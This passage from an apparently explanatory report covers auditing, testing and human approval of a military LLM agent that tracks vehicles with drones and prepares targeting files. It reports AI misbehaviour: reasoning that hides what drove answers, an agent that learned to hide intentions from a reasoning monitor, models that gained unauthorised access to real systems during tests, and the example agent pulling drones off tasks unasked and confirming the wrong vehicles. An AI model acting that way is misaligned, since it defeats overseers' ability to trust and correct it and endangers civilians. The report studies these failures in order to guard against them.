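| 9 | 10:14 | Move drone D-2 for another angle | Accepted | D-2 leaves its task |
| 10 | 10:18 | Create mark M-1: six vehicles, "probable" | Accepted | All units can see M-1 |
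| 11 | 10:20 | Search for vehicle types | V-1: two army trucks in the open; four vehicles under trees, type unknown | None |
| 13 | 10:22 | Search for civilian traffic | First 10 of 14 records; none about trucks at the crossing | None |
| 14 | 10:25 | Send D-2 after the two vehicles from the open ground | Accepted | D-2 follows them |
| 15 | 10:26 | Change M-1 to four vehicles, "confirmed"; sources P-1 and V-1 | Accepted | M-1 reads "confirmed" |
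| 18 | 10:35 | Search the newest pictures | Four vehicles, partly hidden by trees | None |
| 20 | 10:40 | Send a file on the four vehicles in M-1 | Delivered | Targeting staff have the file |

The investigator starts with the file and works backwards. The file's four vehicles came from mark M-1, which the agent last changed at call 15, citing P-1 and V-1. The patrol's report, P-1, does not distinguish between the vehicles. V-1 identifies two army trucks, both in the open, and the agent sent a drone after those two at call 14. By 10:26, the only vehicles anyone had identified as military had left, and the agent used the evidence about them to confirm the four that stayed.

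The two-source check did not catch this. The software confirmed that both reference numbers were genuine and less than an hour old (they were 46 and 6 minutes old). It did not check which vehicles the sources described, and could not easily have done so because M-1 was a single mark for the whole group.

At call 13, the database also returned a warning that never reached the model. It was the twelfth of 14 records, and the scaffolding passed on only the first ten. The record noted that farm trucks often park at the crossing on market days. If the trace held only the database's response, the investigator would wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored the note.

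This evidence is enough for the headquarters to require a separate mark for each vehicle, make the software check that every source refers to the vehicle in question, and pass the model all the results of a civilian traffic search. The trace does not show why the model still treated V-1 as support after the two trucks had left. The model may have mixed up the vehicles, or it may have been biased towards confirming the group once it had marked all six "probable".

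### What the model wrote about its reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Before call 15, the river-crossing agent might have written, "Four vehicles remain. The patrol report and the vehicle recognition both indicate military trucks." This text explains the action only if it reflects what drove the action, a property researchers call faithfulness. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when information in the model's input affects the answer through the written reasoning. Otherwise, some of that information can affect the answer directly and leave no sign in the text.

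A common test of a model's stated reasoning is to plant a hint in a question, find cases where the hint changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models disclosed their reliance on a hint less than 20 percent of the time. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that Anthropic studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where the model wrote a plausible argument for an answer it had produced by a different computation.

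Asking for better explanations does not seem to help much. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested this by having DeepSeek-V3.2 classify 100 short texts as positive or negative and explain why each reasoning step was necessary. The average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but a measure of how much the steps mattered to the answer rose only from 14.1 to 15.4 percent. If the headquarters told its agent to justify every map label, the records would probably be longer but contain little more evidence.

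Evidence is mixed on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, but it also cites a 2026 finding that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Earlier research reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026) found that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

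These results are compatible. Hint experiments mostly use short questions that a model could answer without writing out its reasoning. A plan that coordinates two drones over 40 minutes is harder to produce without written reasoning, so that reasoning is probably more informative. Choosing a label at call 15 is closer to answering a short question, but it is also the step that investigators would most want explained.

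Bindschaedler and colleagues leave raw reasoning out of their recorder because it differs between models and versions, raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and may be something that some vendors' contracts forbid logging. Raw reasoning still seems worth keeping for a military inquiry where the contract allows, in a separate field labelled as model output, because it may suggest a new cause for investigators to test. But the supplier should not train the agent to write reasoning that inspectors like. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes an experiment in which a second model monitored an agent's reasoning for misbehaviour, and the agent learned to hide its intentions when the training pressure was too strong.

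*Position* (2026) describes testing a stated reason by changing the factor cited as decisive and checking whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. For call 15, the investigator would remove V-1 from the input and run the model again. If the model still wrote "confirmed", V-1 was probably not the deciding factor.

### Why running the agent again may give a different result

Investigators cannot safely replay the whole task from the officer's instruction with live tools, because this would move real drones. A replay in simulation may not reproduce what the agent did, because the databases contain new reports, the agent's notes have changed, and the vendor may have withdrawn the model version.

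The model's output also varies, because it usually chooses each word partly at random. An operator can fix the seed, the number that starts the random choices, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result. Small differences in the order of the processors' arithmetic can also change a word. If a changed word leads the agent to pick another drone at call 6, everything afterwards may be different.

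Repeating a single step is more useful. The investigator takes the exact input the model had before call 15 and runs the same model version on it many times with no tools connected. Suppose the model writes "confirmed" in 70 of 100 runs with the original input, in 68 with V-1 removed, and in 9 when each vehicle has its own mark. These figures would suggest that the group mark led to most of the "confirmed" answers and that V-1 had little effect, even though the agent cited it. A single rerun would show very little, because it would have a 95 percent chance of missing a mistake that the model makes one time in 20.

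This only works if the trace contains the complete input, including standing instructions, notes from memory, any summaries of earlier steps and the tool descriptions. OpenTelemetry advises against recording tool descriptions by default because they can be large, so the office has to ask for them. It should also require the vendor to keep every model version used on a live task available for as long as it keeps the traces.

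### How much there is to store and review

If the headquarters runs 30 chains an hour with 20 calls each, it records 14,400 calls a day. At 20 KB per call, that comes to 288 MB a day, or about 105 GB a year, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. The estimate assumes that pictures stay in the imagery archive and that each record contains only the text added since the previous call.

Reading the traces is much harder. At ten minutes per chain, reviewing a day's 720 chains would take 120 hours, or 15 people working eight-hour shifts, so software has to choose most of what people read. It could select every chain with a "confirmed" label or a refused call, plus a random sample of the rest so that reviewers also see mistakes nobody wrote a rule for.

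A log is easier to search when each kind of information has its own field. Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated a prompt injection incident and looked for the policy check on the harmful action. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a query on the structured field returned only the correct match. The team invented both the incident and the queries and compared its system with a very basic log, so the advantage over a mature audit system would probably be smaller.

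### Making changes to the log detectable

After a bad strike, someone with access to the log may want to alter it. A hash chain makes any alteration detectable. A hash is a short code that software computes from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and it is practically impossible to alter the data without changing the hash.

1. The software gives the first record a fixed starting value in place of a previous hash. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), this is the word "GENESIS".
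2. It computes a hash from the starting value and the record's contents, and stores the hash with the record.
3. For each later record, it computes a hash from the previous record's hash, the new record's number and its contents.
4. To check the log, a verifier recomputes every hash from the beginning and reports the first one that does not match.

The hash of record *i* is hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, *r*ᵢ), where *r*ᵢ is the record's contents and H is the hash function. *aiAuthZ* (2026) uses this formula with SHA-256, a standard hash function. The software must always write a record's contents in the same format, because even a change in the order of the fields would change the hash and cause a false alarm.

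Here is part of the river-crossing log, with invented four-character hashes (real ones are much longer):

| Record | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Sends a drone after two vehicles | 7c02 | 91be |
| 15 | Relabels four vehicles "confirmed" | 91be | d3f8 |
| 16 | Searches the register of protected sites | d3f8 | 05aa |

If someone changes "confirmed" to "probable" in record 15, the verifier will recompute the hash and get, say, 6b17 instead of the stored d3f8. That person could replace the stored hash with 6b17, but record 16 would still contain d3f8 as its previous hash. To hide the change, they would have to recompute every hash from record 15 to the end of the log.

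A person who controls the whole log can replace it with a different, internally consistent version. Changing the last record is even easier, because no later record depends on it. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 records. The hash chain alone exposed changes at nine of the ten positions, missing only those to the last record. Sealing the records in batches of 100, each with a combined hash, exposed those as well. Neither method detected an internally consistent replacement of the log. To detect that, the verifier needed a copy of the hashes that the log's owner could not change.

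Bindschaedler and colleagues put this copy on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. They estimate the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 records on a cheap network. A classified headquarters would probably not want to publish even the hashes, because their timing could reveal how busy it is, but it could send them to another command or an inspector general. At 600 calls an hour, a batch of 100 fills every ten minutes, so an intruder could rewrite at most about the last ten minutes of records without creating a mismatch.

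A hash chain cannot establish that the original records were true or complete. If the agent moved a drone through a connection that bypassed the recorder, the chain would still verify. Investigators should therefore compare the trace with the drone system's own log and look for movements that appear in only one of them.

### Units out of contact, classified material and vendors

A unit that loses its connection can keep adding to its own chain, but it cannot send hashes elsewhere. The longer the connection is down, the more records someone could rewrite undetected. Storing the latest hash on a device held by a second officer in the unit would reduce this risk. Clocks may also drift apart, so investigators should use record numbers to establish the order of events within the unit.

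Storage is a constraint on small equipment, although it hardly matters at headquarters. The Defense Innovation Board called for research on the trade-off between storage and after-action reviews in systems with tight weight and power limits. A unit that runs out of space could delete bulky search results first and keep their hashes. An investigator who later finds a copy of a result in the original database can then use the hash to check whether it matches the deleted one.

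When a log includes classified material, its structure should be kept separate from its contents. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the chain is made of small records, each with a time, a tool name and a hash of the contents. The contents are kept in a separate store, where each item is encrypted with its own key. An auditor investigating three calls out of a thousand receives three keys and can check each decrypted item against its hash.

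This protection has limits. Anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch can derive the key for every item in it. The tool names and times stay readable and could reveal a pattern of drone movements, which may itself be secret. A hash also protects short, predictable contents poorly, because an outsider can hash likely values, such as "probable" and "confirmed", and see which one matches. Adding a random value to the contents before hashing them prevents this.

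If part of the work moves to a more highly classified network, the first record there can include the hash of the record documenting the handover. Investigators with access to both networks can then join the two parts of the chain.

The headquarters also has to delete old material without breaking the chain. *aiAuthZ* describes software that erases the contents of old records but keeps the records, and adds a record of the erasure. The chain can still be verified because its hashes never depended on the encrypted contents. If the software erases by destroying keys, it must also destroy the batch key, since anyone with that key could recreate the others. How long to keep the contents should depend on what the chain led to. The headquarters might delete the contents for a routine search after a year, but it should keep the trace that led to a strike for as long as an inquiry could begin.

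Vendors may also hold part of the record, such as which model version answered a request. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log on the operator's systems can reveal tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the operator. This applies both to a vendor and to a headquarters that investigates itself. The government should therefore record every request and response on its own side of the connection and have the vendor send it hashes of the vendor's logs as they grow.

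The contract has to secure access to the vendor's logs before anything goes wrong. Blanchard and colleagues quote Defense Innovation Unit guidance that calls it "a red flag" when a vendor refuses outside or government audits without a very compelling reason, and they would apply the same warning to audits of ethical compliance. A vendor that will not share its logs should raise the same concern, because without them an investigator may not be able to tell which model wrote "confirmed".

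## Testing reliability over many steps

A trace can help an investigator explain one bad file, but before the headquarters relies on the river-crossing agent, a tester has to estimate how often it will produce bad files. Counting wrong labels is enough to test a classifier, but the agent makes 20 calls in a row, and its score on individual calls is a poor guide to how often it gets the whole task right.

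### From single calls to whole tasks

If each call is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* calls are correct with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Calls that are right | 20-call tasks with no mistake | 100-call tasks with no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% |

An agent that gets 99 percent of its calls right would make at least one mistake in 18 percent of 20-call tasks. At 30 tasks an hour, the rate used earlier to estimate log size, that comes to about 131 flawed tasks a day. To complete 99 percent of these tasks without a mistake, the agent could get only about one call in 2,000 wrong.

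These figures assume that the calls are independent, but an agent's calls are not. An agent can notice and fix its mistakes, for example by repeating a failed search or correcting a label when new pictures contradict it. Suppose it gets 1 percent of its calls wrong but fixes four out of five mistakes before the task ends. Then only 0.2 percent of calls leave a lasting mistake, and about 96 percent of tasks succeed.

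The agent can also build on a mistake, because every result stays in the model's input. Suppose that after the first mistake, the chance of another rises from 1 to 10 percent per call. The share of tasks with no mistake stays at 82 percent, since the first mistake is no more likely than before. But tasks with at least one mistake now contain about two on average instead of 1.1, and those mistakes may well support each other. A wrong label is harder to spot when it agrees with a wrong search result.

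If mistakes are not independent, a score of 99 percent per call could mean that anywhere from 80 to 99 percent of 20-call tasks are completed without a mistake. If each wrong call falls in a different task, 20 percent of tasks are flawed, but if the mistakes are concentrated in tasks where every call is wrong, only 1 percent are. The tester can find the real figure only by scoring whole tasks.

The farm truck example is another reason to do this. Every call in that trace ran as requested, and the two-source check at call 15 passed. A tester who counted successful calls would have scored the agent 20 out of 20, even though it produced a file on the wrong vehicles.

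At the end of each test task, the tester should check that the file describes the right vehicles, the map labels are correct and the drones are where they belong. Some checks also have to cover what happened during the task, because the agent could produce a perfect file after leaving the supply road unwatched for half an hour. The test should not require one fixed sequence of tool calls, though, because two good runs can use quite different searches.

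Whole-task scores do not show where a task went wrong or how well the agent recovers, so testers should start some runs midway. They could put a false "probable" label on the map, give the agent pictures that contradict it, and count how often the agent corrects the label. In other runs, the second search could return a report about the wrong bridge. An agent that recovers from 90 percent of these planted mistakes is probably much safer than one that recovers from 20 percent, even if they do equally well on runs without planted mistakes.

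### Succeeding every time

A model's output is partly random, so an agent can succeed on a scene in the morning and fail on the same scene in the afternoon. Two common measures of repeated attempts have confusingly similar names. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, while pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If each attempt at a scene succeeds independently with probability *p*:

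pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

With *p* = 0.9 and *k* = 8, pass@k is almost 100 percent and pass^k is 43 percent. Pass@k suits work such as programming, where someone can run several attempts through a checker and keep one that works. The headquarters gets one file per report and has no answer key, so it should ask suppliers for pass^k.

To estimate pass^k from *n* runs with *c* successes, the tester divides the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes by the number of ways to choose *k* runs from all *n*. With nine successes in ten runs and *k* = 4, that is 126/210, or 60 percent. Raising 0.9 to the fourth power instead gives 66 percent, but this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

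The tester should calculate pass^k for each scene before averaging. Suppose agents A and B both succeed in 90 percent of their runs over ten scenes. Agent A succeeds 90 percent of the time on every scene, so its pass^k for eight attempts is 43 percent. Agent B always succeeds on nine scenes and always fails on the tenth, so its pass^k is 90 percent. Nobody can predict which file agent A will get wrong. Agent B is easier to manage because the headquarters can keep it away from conditions like those in the tenth scene, if it can recognise them in time.

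### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose the programme office wants to claim that fewer than 1 percent of tasks fail. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 percent, the probability of *n* runs without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5 percent at *n* = 299. About 300 runs without a failure therefore support the claim at 95 percent confidence. More generally, *n* runs without a failure support a failure rate below about 3/*n* at the same confidence.

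Any failures make the test longer:

| Claimed failure rate | Runs needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

One of the illustrative requirements for the river-crossing agent allows at most two false "confirmed" labels in 200 test cases, or 1 percent. An agent that only just passes could have a true rate of about 3 percent at the same level of confidence, and an agent with a true rate of exactly 1 percent would fail about one time in three. The requirement is still usable as a pass mark, provided the commander isn't told that a pass proves a rate of 1 percent.

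The office also has to set the number of attempts in advance. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 percent has a 5 percent chance of getting through 299 runs without a failure. If the supplier can make a useless change and repeat the test, up to ten attempts in all, the chance of passing at least once without a failure is about 40 percent. Using new scenes for each attempt prevents the supplier from tuning the agent to the old ones, but it does not prevent the agent from passing by luck.

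If the scoring software detects only 80 percent of failures, the office needs about 373 apparently clean runs instead of 299. A person should therefore check a sample of the passes as well as the failures.

All these numbers apply only to conditions like those in the test. If the tester runs one scene 300 times, the result is good evidence about that scene and very little else. A mixture of scenes and repeats falls somewhere in between, and survey statisticians have a simple correction for it:

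effective number of runs = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number per scene, and ρ measures how alike the results for one scene are, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different scenes) to 1 (identical). With 30 scenes, ten runs each and ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs give as much information as about 55 independent runs. If none of them fails, they support an upper limit on the failure rate of just above 5 percent, rather than below 1 percent. The tester then has to assume a value for ρ, because a test with no failures gives no information about how failures cluster.

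The tester should therefore spend most of the runs on different scenes and repeat only some of them. At 40 minutes each, 300 runs take 200 hours, or ten hours with 20 simulated headquarters in parallel. Doing all 300 live would take about 1,200 drone movements. A realistic plan is to do nearly all the runs in simulation and a few live, mainly to check that the simulation behaves like the real equipment.

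Testing alone cannot support claims about very rare failures. To show that the agent marks a hospital as a target less than once in 10,000 tasks, the tester would need about 30,000 runs without that error in suitable conditions. It is more practical to have ordinary software reject any target label at a registered protected site, and then test that software directly. This does not protect a hospital that is missing from the register.

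### What the Pentagon's test guidance covers

The Pentagon has detailed test guidance for AI, but much of it leaves out the kind of model that runs an agent. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is the main policy on operational testing, meaning testing in conditions close to real use. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". Officials intend to update it when test procedures for these mature. The manual would therefore cover a vehicle classifier among the agent's tools but not the language model that decides when to use it.

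Developmental testing, done while engineers are still building the system, has a similar gap. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) leaves generative AI testing to future releases. A separate guidebook from the department (2025) covers autonomous systems. As of May 2026, the office responsible for both guidebooks still had no formally approved policy on AI, according to the department's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*.

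As that office explains, a tester who has measured a radio's range at 10 and 20 degrees can usually estimate it at 15, because engineers understand how temperature affects radios. Machine learning has no comparable theory, and a small change in the input can greatly change the output. If the river-crossing agent does well with pictures that are 10 minutes old and an hour old, it will probably do well with pictures that are 30 minutes old, but nobody can derive that from the two results.

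Many of the methods in the manual work for agents anyway, and an office can adopt them voluntarily:

- *Independent test data.* Testers keep a set of cases that the developers never see and that shares nothing with the training data. They add to it over time and include some wrong inputs.
- *Combinatorial testing.* Testers systematically combine conditions. If picture age, tree cover, civilian traffic and the language of the best report each have three settings, there are 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen scenes include every pair of settings. These nine would miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions coincide.
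- *Differential testing.* Testers give the same scene to similar systems, such as two versions of the agent, and investigate where the results differ.
- *Fuzz testing.* Testers feed in random or unexpected inputs. For this agent, those could include an empty search result, a duplicate report or a drone that accepts an order and doesn't move.

The manual also requires testers to measure how often a system performs unintended tasks, and how well users can predict its behavior and react when it does something unexpected. These measures suit the agent better than accuracy does, because it may track the two departing vehicles with perfect accuracy even though the officer never asked it to follow them.

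Formal methods, which the 2025 guidebook recommends alongside physical tests, use mathematics to prove that software has a certain property. They could be useful for the ordinary software around the model. For example, an engineer might prove that no sequence of requests can send a drone more than 20 km from the crossing, but there is no similar proof that the model will choose the right drone.

In December 2024 CDAO launched a version of its toolkit for generative AI projects. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) describes it as a set of specific assessments and tools. The Defense Innovation Unit has since asked companies for an evaluation harness, which is software that connects to AI models, runs tests and scores the results. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*, the harness should support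 tests of agents, tests with an adversary and tests with a person in the loop, all in a simulated environment. Such a harness would be close to what the river-crossing tester needs, but the notice is only a request for proposals.

In the presidential memorandum NSPM-11, the White House gave the director of national intelligence and the secretary of defense, who is to work through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. The methods must also cover keeping high-security AI systems working after delivery. A separate roadmap, due in 90 days, "should include" an AI test range if Congress provides the money.

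Neither the methods nor a test range was public by early December. Officials may still have met the deadlines, because the methods first go to two White House officials for review, and some may be classified. The nearest public document is October advice from the NSA (2026) and other agencies on preparing for and managing incidents related to what they call "Super Intelligence", but it is not a test method. A programme office with the right clearances should ask the NSA for the current draft.

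*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, which requires a standard assessment framework, also makes CDAO responsible for business systems that use AI models and for department-wide guidance on commercial models. That guidance could matter for the river-crossing agent, whose model is probably commercial, even if the agent has too few users to count as a major system.

Test policy has problems outside AI too. In a December 2025 report on weapons testing, GAO recommended that the department involve testers in planning purchases, test in repeated rounds and keep asking users for their views. The department fully agreed with seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Repeated testing matters more for an agent than for most weapons because an agent's parts change so often.

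### Whether the agent understood the order

An agent can competently carry out a task other than the one the officer meant. "Confirm the report" could mean "find out whether the report is true" or "find support for the report". An agent that follows the second meaning will probably do well in every test scene where the vehicles really are military.

Sahoo proposes testing for this directly, with a measure called the interpretive alignment score:

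1. A panel of military operators writes typical instructions in the words they would actually use, and records precisely what each one means.
2. A red team, whose members play the enemy, prepares misleading situations with false reports, faked sensor data or planted instructions.
3. The agent receives each instruction in both normal and misleading situations.
4. Evaluators work out what the agent took the instruction to mean from its actions and, where available, its written reasoning. They then measure how far this is from the recorded meaning.

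For *N* test instructions, the score is:

IAS = 1 − (1/*N*) × Σ d(intended meaningᵢ, actual meaningᵢ)

The distance d is between 0 (the same meaning) and 1 (completely different). A score of 1 therefore means that the agent understood everything as intended. The agency buying the agent sets a minimum score, and an agent below it does not go into service.

The distance function d is difficult to design. Sahoo acknowledges its design as a limitation and gives no formula for it. Software that converts sentences into lists of numbers and compares them could measure the distance, but it may rate "follow the two vehicles" as very close to "do not follow the two vehicles". A second language model could judge the distance instead, but it could misinterpret the order in the same way as the agent.

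A checklist of what the officer meant is more laborious but easier to defend. Suppose the panel records four points for the instruction "Confirm the report and prepare a file", and the tester scores the agent's behaviour in the original example:

| What the officer meant | Did the agent do it? | Equal weights | Weights by importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for evidence against the report | Yes, at call 13 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
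| Leave drones that are watching something on their tasks | No, at call 6 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Report any vehicles that leave, but don't follow them | No, at call 14 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Send the file only to the targeting staff | Yes, at call 20 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

The distance is the total weight of the points the agent got wrong. It is 0.5 with equal weights and 0.3 with the other set, so the same behaviour scores either 0.5 or 0.7 on this instruction. If the minimum score were 0.6, the agent would fail with equal weights and pass with the other set. The panel should therefore agree on the weights before the test, and several officers should separately write down what they take the instruction to mean. If two experienced officers differ by 0.2, an agent that differs from one of them by 0.2 may not have misunderstood anything.

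An average score can also hide serious failures. An agent that is off by 0.05 on every instruction scores 0.95, and so does one that interprets 95 of 100 instructions perfectly and does the exact opposite of the other five. Testers should report the worst cases alongside the average, and should score normal situations separately from those in which an enemy is trying to mislead the agent. A combined score of 0.87 could hide a score of 0.96 in the first and 0.78 in the second.

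Sahoo also uses the score to monitor a mission in progress, with an alert below 0.7, but does not explain how to calculate it then. In the test, the panel has recorded the right meaning of each instruction beforehand, but a new order given during an operation would have no such record.

The score has no trial results yet, only Sahoo's scenario with the eight drones. In it, three drones wrongly conclude from falsified sensor data that a valuable target is nearby, yet the score only falls from 0.95 to 0.93. That is reasonable if the drones still understand their orders and are only wrong about the facts. But a high score is then no evidence that an agent's beliefs are right, so this test cannot replace the scenes with planted false reports.

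### When a test reaches real systems

The test environment also needs to be tested. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its most powerful models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-release cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI made a similar disclosure.

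In a later assessment, Anthropic examined whether Mythos 5 had attacked real systems only because it thought they were part of a simulation. Researchers edited the transcript of an incident to make it clearer that the situation was real. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions, which counts against the simulation explanation. Changing one fact and running the model again is a useful technique for any tester.

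Anthropic described the behaviour as misaligned but narrow. The models pursued no goal beyond solving the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and did not try to hide evidence of what they did. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. This is the developer's assessment of its own models, and it is less reassuring for armed forces, which may give some agents exactly that job. It is also weak evidence about the river-crossing agent, which has no tools for attacking anything.

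The headquarters should make the test environment safe whether or not the agent treats it as a simulation. The simulated drone tool should have no password or network route that works on real drones, and someone other than the supplier should check this before the first run. Telling the agent in its instructions that "this is a simulation" provides no protection, and it makes the test less realistic because models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

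Each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single copy of a model, so they are not evidence about how agents behave in teams. If the headquarters uses several agents, the tester has to test them together. One agent might correctly report "two army trucks and four vehicles of unknown type", while the agent that receives its summary reads only "six vehicles, including army trucks". Both agents could pass if tested separately. The 2024 manual requires testers to evaluate AI models together with the other models and components they work with, and that is the right approach for agents too.

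### What to test again after a change

In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) says it wants to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and makes this "a primary procurement criterion". The strategy also lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. A programme office that needs six months to retest its agent will probably not be given that long.

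Thirty days can be enough for this testing if the office prepares. The 300 simulated runs take ten hours on 20 parallel copies. At 15 minutes per run, human checking adds 75 hours, or about a week for two testers. Writing 300 new scenes would take much longer, so the office should build up a reserve of unused scenes between updates. Automated testing makes the deadline feasible, and the 2024 manual calls for it "to the maximum extent possible".

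To compare an old and a new model, the tester should run both on the same scenes and look at where their results differ. Suppose the new model fails 12 scenes that the old one passed, and passes 4 that the old one failed. If the two were equally reliable, a split at least this bad for the new model would occur only about 4 percent of the time. The new model is therefore probably worse for this job, even if it scores higher on public benchmarks. The tester should read the 12 failures before anyone chooses between the models, since one harmful mistake can matter more than several harmless ones.

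How much to repeat depends on what has changed:

| Change | Test again | What can usually stand |
|---|---|---|
| New language model | All whole-task scenes, recovery from planted mistakes, and understanding of orders | Proofs and tests of the ordinary software, after a short check that the new model connects to it properly |
| New standing instructions | Understanding of orders, plus a broad sample of whole tasks | Tests of individual tools |
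| Changed tool, such as a database that ranks results differently | The tool itself and every scene that depends on it, including those with planted civilian records | Scenes that don't use the tool |
| Additional tool | Whole tasks, because the agent may now choose a different route, and combinations of the new tool with the old ones | Tests of the old tools on their own |
| New mission or area | New scenes from that mission, with their own sample-size calculation, and understanding of the orders that officers will give there | Tests of software limits, if the limits stay the same |
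| New enemy methods | Misleading situations that use those methods | Normal scenes |

A change of mission is the easiest change to overlook because it can happen without any change to the software. Suppose the headquarters starts using the agent to check reports of vehicles at a port. The model, tools and instructions may all be the same, but the port has container trucks, cranes and far more civilian traffic. The 300 runs without a failure at river crossings don't establish any particular failure rate at the port.

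Under the 2024 manual, programme managers must set criteria for when a system in service needs retesting, and the test strategy must include a plan for monitoring changes in the system and its surroundings. Testers must also support ways to return to an earlier version if a new one performs badly. For an agent that depends on a vendor's model, this is another reason for the contract to require the vendor to keep old versions available.

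## Placing human approval where it can change the outcome

The headquarters can use tests to estimate roughly how often its agent will write a wrong label, but a person might catch a particular wrong label before other units see it, which tests can't do. The programme office can therefore require approval points, where the agent must wait for a named person's decision before continuing along the action chain. An approval point is useful only if that person has the time and evidence to notice a mistake while they can still prevent some of its effects.

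### Five ways to involve a person

A person can approve every tool call, only the consequential ones, the agent's plan, or the finished file. They can instead supervise the agent and step in when something looks wrong.

The table assumes one officer and 30 chains an hour, each like the 20-call chain in the river-crossing example. Eight of the 20 calls in each chain are consequential because they affect other people directly: four drone movements, three map edits and the message to the targeting staff.

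| Option | Decisions per hour | Time for each | What the person must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every call | 600 | 6 seconds | The tool, its exact inputs and the calls so far |
| Approve consequential calls | 240 | 15 seconds | The proposed change, who it affects, and the original evidence for and against it |
| Approve the plan | 30, plus one for each major change | 2 minutes at most | The intended searches, the drones the agent may take, and what would make it change the plan |
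| Approve the finished file | 30 | 2 minutes | The file, the original records, what the agent found but left out, and what it has already changed |
| Supervise and intervene | None required | About 20 chains to watch at once | The current state of each chain, alerts, and a control that works in time |

Approving every call is manageable when one person uses one agent. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) mention AutoGPT, an early agent whose user had to authorise each action. At the headquarters, 12 of every 20 requests would be searches. Most would look harmless, so the officer would probably be pressing "yes" out of habit by the time a map edit appeared.

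Approving only the consequential calls removes the searches, but 15 seconds per decision is still very little. It also assumes that the requests arrive evenly. If they arrive at random, a queue forms even when the officer is fast enough on average. A standard formula for such queues is:

average wait = *s* × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here *s* is the average time per decision and ρ is the share of the officer's time that decisions take up. With a request every 15 seconds on average, ρ = *s*/15. An officer who takes 12 seconds per decision keeps the agents waiting 48 seconds on average. At 14 seconds the wait is 196 seconds, and at 15 the queue grows without limit. (The formula assumes that decision times vary a lot. If every decision took equally long, the waits would be half as long.)

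Proper checks take longer than that. Suppose it takes 30 seconds to check a drone movement, 20 seconds for an ordinary map edit, three minutes for a "confirmed" label and five minutes for the file. Each chain would then take 10 minutes 40 seconds to check, which adds up to more than five hours of checking for every hour of operation. The headquarters would need at least six officers, and preferably seven to keep the queue short. It would help to send each request to the person who knows most about it. For example, the officer who allocates surveillance could decide on drone movements, since that officer knows what else the drones are watching.

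When the officer approves the plan, nothing has happened yet, so it can be changed without any loss. The officer can forbid taking a drone off the supply road or insist on a search for civilian traffic before anything is labeled. But nobody knew at that point that two vehicles would drive away. If each chain needs two more approvals for changes like this, the officer must make 90 decisions an hour, with 40 seconds for each.

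An officer who approves only the finished file has two minutes to do so, and by then the agent has already chosen what to look at. In the farm truck case, the officer could read the file carefully and find nothing wrong because it omits the note about market days. Rejecting the file also wouldn't undo the agent's earlier actions.

Supervision requires decisions only when something goes wrong, so it is the easiest option to staff. But each chain lasts 40 minutes, so about 20 are running at any moment. An officer who looks at each for 15 seconds returns to the same one every five minutes. In the farm truck case, the agent sent a drone after the departing vehicles and wrote "confirmed" a minute later, so the officer could easily have missed both. An officer who does notice also needs a reliable way to stop the agent mid-task.

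### How people respond to a machine's advice

More time does not guarantee a better check, because people tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, which is called automation bias. Experimental evidence from military settings is limited, and the most relevant comes from two related survey experiments.

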